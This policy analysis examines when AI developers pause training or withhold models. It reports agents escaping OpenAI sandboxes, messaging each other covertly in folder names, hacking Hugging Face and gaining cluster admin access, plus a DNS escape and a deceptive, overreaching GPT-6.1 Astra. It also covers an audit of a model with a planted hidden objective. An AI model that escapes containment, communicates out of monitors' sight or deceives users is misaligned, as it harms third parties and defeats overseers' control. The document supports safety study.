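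Other industries call an argument of this kind a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) extended the idea from deployment to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

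### Evidence of danger and evidence of alignment

Most existing gates depend on capability. The developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous and continues training unless the tests show that it can. METR found in its survey of safety frameworks that companies typically run such tests during training and before and after deployment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a condition of this type. If a model in development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The trigger is fairly precise, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

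An alignment gate reverses the burden of proof, because it stops a training run when the developer has no evidence either way, whereas a capability gate lets the run proceed. Alignment evidence is also harder to collect. A developer can show that a model can hack a browser by watching it do so, but watching the model cannot show that it will never do so without permission.

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals. Anthropic expects early safety arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on models' limited capabilities. As models improve, it wants developers to add evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage, along with monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety argument, Anthropic wants developers to consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence.

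This last problem would remain even with a lenient pass mark and an honest judge. It is also the main reason to look for evidence inside the network, which might be harder for a model to fake than its written output.

### What an interpretability pass mark could be

The strictest condition for further training would be a full explanation of how the current model works, which no researcher can provide. A much weaker condition would be that detectors find no sign of deception in the model's internal activity. A developer could meet that condition with poor detectors, so it would also have to require proof that the detectors work.

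Anthropic tried a way of obtaining such proof in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to find it. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would score highly. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others it had not been trained to exploit.

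Three of the four teams found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (which split a network's activity into many separate features that people can try to name), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke strange behavior. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

A regulator could set a pass mark for the exercise, requiring auditors to find planted objectives in, say, nine out of ten test models before anyone relied on their inspection of the real one. Three successes in four attempts fall short of that, and are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. If auditors do find a hidden goal three-quarters of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers a 10 percent chance of a hidden goal to about 2.7 percent. That is a large improvement for the price of an audit, but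 few people would accept that risk if the model could cause a catastrophe.

The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the documents that had taught the model about reward models were in its training data, where the teams with access could find them. When a model acquires a goal by accident, there are no such documents to find.

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei was optimistic that interpretability methods would improve, and he set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He imagined a kind of brain scan for AI and expected developers to make such examinations a formal part of testing and deploying their most capable models. He also worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready.

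Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published more discouraging results a month earlier, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, much simpler detectors trained on labeled examples, at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes did better, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

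DeepMind's finding weakens the case for audits less than it appears to. A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, so it suits known dangers, such as requests for help with a weapon. Anthropic's teams did not know what they were looking for, and a method that provides thousands of named features to search may help in that situation even if it is a poor detector. But making further training conditional on an audit requires both a way to search for unknown goals and a measurement reliable enough to compare with the pass mark.

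Developers have since begun using interpretability regularly without making training depend on it. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability, and attacks designed to test its auditing methods. The results inform a broader judgment, and no particular finding stops a run. A violation flagged by OpenAI's internal-activity detectors can lead to a pause, but a run does not have to pass an interpretability test before it starts.

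### How agents escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes

OpenAI's first halt followed a failure that evidence of a more ordinary kind could have revealed. When OpenAI tests a model, it runs the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the code can reach. In many training experiments, the sandboxes had no internet access, but models could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet.

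OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26 an agent made Artifactory send internet requests on its behalf. Agents shared such tricks in their notes, and by late June some had administrator access. On July 4 their activity crashed the service.

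The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route that the agents had used, and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the notes. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and were leaving messages for one another in folder names. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

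OpenAI repaired the software and resumed the evaluations without establishing why agents meant to work alone were cooperating to get around its controls. Requiring an explanation before restarting might have prevented what followed.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the unsolved group. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had accidentally left in public. Over the next two days agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and take over several groups of machines.

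METR (2026), which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents refused to take part, and one hesitated to run unauthorized code but carried on after another agent posted "GO".

Many agents already had the answers they needed. They had read online that the test also checked whether a solver had used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for material that would satisfy the check. OpenAI's own version of the test did not include this check, and the agents gained no points from days of hacking.

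OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. When the company later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on July 19, when they already had administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

OpenAI also looked back at a training run that had contributed to the model. During that run, agents had probed for hidden files, tested the limits of their tools, and engaged in serious unauthorized communication at increasing rates. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is the strongest argument in the record for an alignment gate, because the warning signs were in data OpenAI already had. Small trial runs may miss behavior that grows as training continues, so a gate would also need checkpoints inside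 the large run.

### The summer pause

Immediately after discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately. It also locked away the weights of the model responsible and moved staff to security and alignment.

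OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models it intended to release, but on August 18 a significant number of other research projects were still waiting for safer computing environments. OpenAI did not quantify the "great cost and delays". If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, it lasted 38 days, until August 28.

Another trigger besides the breach came on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggests this may have been the first time a leading lab slowed down over what its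 own AI could do.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. Astra would have reached the same rating without the breach, so a written capability gate probably accounts for part of the delay. But OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after a public scandal, when approving the model would have been unusually embarrassing.

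The hold on the largest run resembles an alignment gate more closely. OpenAI named the evidence it wanted and a consequence, but it did not publish a pass mark, and it judged the evidence itself. It later wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit overseeing OpenAI must answer for these decisions, including how quickly training and evaluation resumed after partial repairs, because the company made commitments on this subject to state attorneys general when it restructured.

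OpenAI also set a smaller requirement, an alignment evaluation before Astra's wider internal deployment, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, follows the same pattern. The company relies mainly on sandboxes during research and tests alignment when a model is ready for internal use. By then, the developer has paid for most of the training, so a failed test wastes much more money than it would before the run.

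### The September halt

On September 20, an agent training on a search task found that its sandbox did not properly filter DNS traffic (DNS translates website names into network addresses) and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese state television report by 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, describes a much faster response from OpenAI than in July. The alignment monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, people began reviewing it three minutes later, and they ended the training run after two and a half hours. OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers and rated the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

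*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause came hours after the company disclosed on September 25 that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, though the agents did not appear to have disclosed nonpublic information. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

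Training resumed on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the halt began on the day OpenAI made its decision, it lasted six days. OpenAI cut off its training environments from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. The company fixed the previously unknown flaws before it resumed training.

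This exercise tested containment, not alignment. An agent that tries to cheat but cannot escape containment is safer than one that can escape. However, OpenAI's tests did not address whether training still rewarded the attempt. The table compares OpenAI's actions with the parts of a gate on further training.

| | Critical rule in OpenAI's framework | Hold on the largest run, summer 2026 | September halt |
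|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in development reaches Critical ability | The breach and early evidence about Astra | A research model reached the internet without permission |
| Evidence | Safeguards that work during development | Good behavior in smaller runs, and tests of safeguards | Attempts by agents to escape, and repairs |
| Pass mark | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | Not published | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
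| Judge | OpenAI's leadership, under a board committee | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Consequence | Development slows or stops | The run waits | Training stays paused |

### Anthropic's August position

Four days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing, though in their case someone had accidentally given them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the companies' positions a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more publicly cautious of the two.

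Both companies may have been right. A pause adds little if safeguards reliably contain a model, and OpenAI had just learned that its safeguards did not. But OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents got out, so a developer's belief in its own controls is weak evidence that they work. Anthropic had moved away from its August position by November, when it delayed training its next generation of models.

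Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause. In her view, pacing AI development means that labs take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. How strict this condition is depends on the standards.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI wants other developers to accept limits too. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested basing the limits on Pachocki's yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

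A model that reads a text gives a probability to each token before seeing it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that models could go below only with stronger safeguards.

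The measure has several advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it with little computation during pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools, and every lab can apply it to the same text. Unlike a limit on computing power, it reflects improvements in algorithms. But labs would have to settle some details first, since models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, each needing 750 bits to encode it. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 8 and about 13.5. Measuring bits per character avoids this problem.

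Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

The Hugging Face breach supports his last objection. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models through the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents became more likely to cheat and to communicate without permission. The model behind the breach was also about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit that allowed Sol would probably have allowed that model too.

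A developer close to the limit might also game it by making its model seem worse at prediction, the opposite of what developers normally want. For example, it could leave certain kinds of text out of pretraining and teach the same skills later. Keeping the test text secret would not prevent this, so a limit on perplexity would work better alongside tests of what the finished model can do.

Even with a perfect measure to trigger a pause, the labs would still have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard and who decides. OpenAI left both decisions to itself in its own pauses. The proposal would add a common limit for every developer that signed, so each would lose less ground by stopping there.

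### Whether it takes an incident

OpenAI's pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always prevents developers from stopping. OpenAI announced its summer pause just after Anthropic had argued that it did not need one, and while both companies were preparing to go public. In September OpenAI paused again after an incident that it had contained within hours. A company that paused only when the public forced it to would probably have treated the September escape as a success for its monitoring.

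But OpenAI halted its frontier training only after the breach, not when early signs appeared in May. OpenAI blamed poor communication inside the company, which could also happen at a monopoly. The company had also shown some willingness to stop without a public scandal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, describes how staff using a new long-running model saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. This cost much less than stopping training, since only a limited group of staff had been using the model.

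Gan's model may reconcile the two observations. In the model, a racing lab will delay a month only if doing so cuts the danger by about 8.3 percent, while a lab without rivals needs a cut of only 0.25 percent. A developer that learns its agents can break into other companies may raise its estimate of the benefit above 8.3 percent and pause despite its rivals. Competition could still be deterring every pause whose expected benefit lies between the two figures, which would go unobserved.

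After an incident, a company also has more to lose by continuing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI, which had already lost several senior safety staff, would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Rivals can hire those people, so in this case competition for staff was a reason to slow down. Freedman expected the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

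The pauses are therefore poor evidence about how developers behave when nothing has gone wrong, which is when a standing condition on further training matters most. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also left open whether the labs' financial ambitions would override their safety concerns.

### What a gate costs, and whether rivals prevent one

The cost of a gate depends mostly on how long it pauses training. The table assumes that each week of delay costs $0.4 billion, a figure suggested by Anthropic's growth in mid-2026, and that the pause delays the next launch by its full length.

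| Length of the wait | Revenue deferred |
|---|---|
| 6 days, as in OpenAI's September halt | About $0.3 billion |
| 2 weeks, as in its summer pause in reinforcement learning | $0.8 billion |
| 38 days, the likely hold on its largest run | About $2.2 billion |
| 6 weeks, the minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November | $2.4 billion |
| 1 year, for a developer waiting on an interpretability method | About $21 billion |

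As with other delays, the permanent loss would usually be much smaller, though the table leaves out engineering work and idle chips. The estimate for the year-long wait is the least certain, because a developer that fell a year behind would probably lose customers for good.

A routine gate could be far cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing power for a large run and another 5 percent, or $50 million, on the trial that has to come first. If the trial also delays the launch by a week, it defers $0.4 billion in revenue, so the developer would save more by running the trial alongside its other preparations than by making it smaller.

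The claim that competition deters pauses of a few days to several weeks after an incident is *contradicted*. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic also paused, in a close race and without a promise from rivals to do the same. The claim that competition weakened a standing promise to halt until safeguards are ready is *documented* in Anthropic's case, since the company dropped its promise in February 2026 and cited rivals as a reason.

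OpenAI has not published a pass mark for alignment, but competition's role in that is *not shown*, because nobody yet knows what the mark should be. OpenAI's preference for a shared limit is *inferred* evidence that competition deters it from adopting one alone. Lehane wrote that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough and called for common standards on when development should slow or stop. He also argued that if a developer could not meet the standard without slowing down, safety should take priority.

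The evidence also doesn't show that competition has prevented developers from making further training conditional on interpretability results. Three of four teams found the planted objective in one deliberately altered model, which is not enough to support a pass mark for a frontier system. If auditors could reliably find planted objectives in models like those on sale, and developers still refused to make training depend on the findings, competition would be a much more plausible reason.

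## Withholding a finished model

A developer that withholds a finished model has already paid for it and gives up some or all of what the model would have earned, whereas a gate on further training stops a developer before it pays for a run.

Developers have withheld models in four ways. They have delayed a launch until they finished some safety work. They have restricted access to a model, selling it only to chosen customers and often for a chosen purpose. They have sold a model to everyone with a fallback, a weaker model that answers the riskiest requests. And they have cancelled a release and waited for a successor.

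### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first model, the original Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not sell it until March 2023. The company explained that month that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI by demonstrating what its models could do. It was now willing to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

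While Anthropic was withholding Claude, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Nobody knows how many of them Claude would have won, since Anthropic was a small company with few chips. Anthropic had held Claude back partly because it feared speeding up the whole field, and released it once other companies had caught up enough that Claude would add little to the field's pace.

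### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the general public. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned them into working attacks by itself. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that the skills that help defenders would also help attackers if anyone could buy access to the model. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision.

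Anthropic instead offered the model to organizations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page include its competitors Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later widened the group to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

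Withholding the model was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Users also have to install the repairs quickly, because a public fix can reveal to attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

Anthropic was able to wait partly because its rivals were behind. When it released a model of this class in June, the next-best model on a widely watched index was its own Claude Opus 4.8, four points lower, according to *Behold Mythos!*. By then, at least, Anthropic could withhold its best model and still sell a better one than any rival.

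Anthropic's sales also grew quickly in those months. Its annualized revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to more than $47 billion by the June launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Sales might have grown faster with Mythos on the market, but there is no sign that customers left because they could not have it.

### Safety or a shortage of chips

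Some people doubted that Anthropic was withholding Mythos for safety. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes skeptics who wondered whether the company could not handle the extra demand. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic could not, though OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look short of computing power. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety.

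The best evidence for the skeptics came from Anthropic itself. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, the company wrote in a draft blog post, published by accident, that Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and that it would have to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Claude was already having outages because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and nine weeks later it sold the model's successor for $10 and $50. Price is not the same as cost, but a 60 percent cut suggests that Anthropic had made the model much cheaper to run.

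However, safety is a better explanation for the restriction than a shortage of chips, which does not explain who got the model. A company that only wanted to limit demand could have raised the price until few enough customers were left. Anthropic instead ruled out every use except security and offered up to $100 million of scarce capacity as credits. The shortage does help explain why the company could bear the restriction.

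The shortage reduces the cost of withholding a model because a developer cannot lose sales it could not have made anyway. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote in 2025 that "marginal costs now exist again" on the internet. A website can usually serve one more visitor for almost nothing, but each answer from a reasoning model uses chips that could have served someone else.

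Suppose a developer's existing models earn $1 billion a week and fill nine-tenths of its chips. Customers want to buy $0.5 billion a week of a new model, which earns 20 percent more per chip. The spare chips could meet only about $0.13 billion of that demand. To meet the rest, the developer would have to move chips from its old models, giving up about $0.31 billion in sales to earn $0.37 billion. The launch would add about $0.19 billion a week, so a two-week delay would defer less than $0.4 billion, compared with $1 billion for a developer with enough spare chips to meet all the demand.

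If Anthropic needed most of the nine weeks anyway to make Mythos affordable to run, withholding it for safety reasons cost the company almost nothing. Outsiders cannot tell how long that work took.

### Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the version of the model with safeguards, for general use on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The distillation classifiers protect Anthropic's lead as well as public safety, so competition gives the company a reason to keep them.

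Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That confidence rested on testing in which outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release.

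Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announcement that its priority was to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, would go to Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore shorten a delay by using a cruder filter, which shifts the burden from the company to the customers whose work the filter interrupts.

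For most customers that cost was small. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, and Opus 4.8 sold for half the price of Fable 5. If those sessions were of average size and Anthropic charged the lower price for all of them, it would lose at most 2.5 percent of Fable's revenue. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 but usually got Opus 4.8 would have much more reason to leave.

Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this carried "real costs" with customers. Mowshowitz gives the policy as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, which is the closest thing to evidence of lost business in any of these cases. However, the policy began with the release and was unrelated to withholding the model.

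By September, Anthropic was easing the filters. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Axios linked this to Anthropic's upcoming share sale. But the company had already promised to narrow the filters when it launched Fable 5, and fewer false alarms can mean better filters as easily as weaker ones. This evidence does not show what part rivals played.

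### When the government set the date

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order barring foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

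Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on June 26. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. At least one rival was also restricted in the meantime. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

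This episode is useful because Anthropic did not choose it, and the government did not time it to suit the company. Companies are most likely to withhold a model when doing so costs them little, for instance when they are ahead of competitors or short of chips, so the cases they choose tend to understate the cost of caution. A sudden withdrawal should also cost more per day than a delay because it interrupts customers' ongoing work, although few customers can have come to depend on Fable in three days.

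Fortune (2026) warned that the order might cool investors' interest in Anthropic's share sale. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated the effect. Its central forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion because the order did not affect the Opus and Sonnet models behind Anthropic's fast-growing coding product. But the estimated chance of a share sale by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 percent, and the pessimistic valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. That pessimistic valuation recovered to about $720 billion after the government relented. Anthropic then priced its shares on November 18, four weeks before the date FutureSearch had thought most likely.

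Those figures are one forecaster's judgments, but Anthropic's revenue supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts sales in the first half of the year at $16.286 billion. The second quarter accounted for $11.6 billion of this, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Sales therefore grew by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter, when the public could buy the company's best model for only three days. They grew by $5.2 billion in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale from the first day.

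Many things affect quarterly sales, so the comparison cannot show how fast Anthropic would have grown with Fable on sale in April. But if withholding its flagship for most of a quarter had been ruinous, these numbers should show some sign of it.

### The delay of Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its new security rules, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. Astra went on sale on September 3, just under four weeks after the announcement.

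OpenAI was in a weaker position during its delay than Anthropic was in April. Anthropic already had Fable 5 on the market, SpaceX released a competitive model during the wait, and Anthropic released more models in the same week as Astra. But OpenAI's own framework and the recent Hugging Face break-in would have made an immediate release hard to defend.

When OpenAI released Astra, it also gave only a few testers the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and it put checks on everyone else's use. When the monitor pauses an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it, while a task that runs through a customer's own software stops. OpenAI expected these checks to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company also reported a "significant compute cost" from monitoring customers' tasks.

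OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. By September 11, eight days after the launch, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If the company had launched Astra in August, it would probably have had to turn away many of the same people. Its delay therefore lost fewer sales than the demand for Astra suggests.

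The shortage gave OpenAI another reason not to delay Astra. Astra does the same work with fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in hacking tests, and Fortune describes it as more efficient generally. If it needs fewer chips per task, then during every week of delay OpenAI was serving customers with a less efficient model. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was so large that selling it widely would have made Anthropic's shortage worse.

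### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

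Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to hide what it had and had not done during its tasks, and used outside tools and services without permission. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, where an agent that exceeds its instructions can do the most damage before anyone notices.

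Competition among AI labs was as close as it had been all year. Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both came out before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow down alongside other labs, but that competitors could refuse. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI canceled its next flagship model on its own.

The cancellation probably delayed less revenue than one might expect from losing a whole model. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two smaller sister models the week before, so customers had something new to buy. The replacement arrived two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on the model's final training, though it may have been able to reuse the earlier, more expensive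 stages, as developers often do.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have hurt the people who paid for it, so concern for its reputation alone might have led OpenAI to hold the model back. Mythos Preview is a better test of whether a company will give up sales to protect outsiders, because its customers would have been delighted with it and misuse would mostly have harmed other people.

### Withheld models at work inside the company

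A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and the company continued to use it heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work, according to its risk report on the model. Withholding the model from customers does not reduce the danger that report addresses, which is that an AI with wide access inside a company might tamper with that company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

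The Hugging Face attack shows that this danger extends beyond the company, since the model mainly responsible was internal and no customer had ever used it. According to Fortune, OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

Whether internal use undermines a decision to withhold a model depends on the reason for withholding it. Anthropic was worried about attackers buying Mythos Preview, not about its own programmers using it. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and a deceptive agent is at least as worrying inside an AI company as outside one. Jain said that development has to be safe inside the company as well as after release. If OpenAI's staff kept using the model, the cancellation removed only part of the danger.

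A developer probably also gives up less by withholding a model from the public than by withholding it from its own researchers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer that believes this would lose far more by taking its best model away from its researchers than by postponing sales for a few weeks. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, so it did not need revenue from Mythos to continue its research. When chips are scarce, keeping a model off the market can even leave more of them for research.

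That argument has limits, because both companies did restrict internal use to some extent. Anthropic made Mythos Preview pass a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use it widely, and OpenAI stopped some of its own work with Astra in August. The training pauses that summer were similar but more expensive concessions. But the review took only one day of the six weeks in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself, and neither company has promised to stop using a model internally if it considers the model too dangerous to sell.

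### What withholding cost, and whether rivals prevent it

The table values each week off the market at $0.4 billion, a rough figure based on Anthropic's growth in mid-2026. For OpenAI, this is only a guess at the right scale.

| Model | Time off general sale | Revenue deferred at that rate | Main reason to expect less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 weeks | $3.6 billion | Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone |
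| Claude Fable 5, withdrawn by order | 19 days | $1.1 billion | Customers could still use Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 4 weeks | $1.6 billion | OpenAI was turning away subscribers even after the launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 2 to 6 weeks | $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion | It would have replaced a model about a month old |

These sales were deferred, and the developers probably recovered most of them. No company has published a figure for revenue or customers lost in any of these cases.

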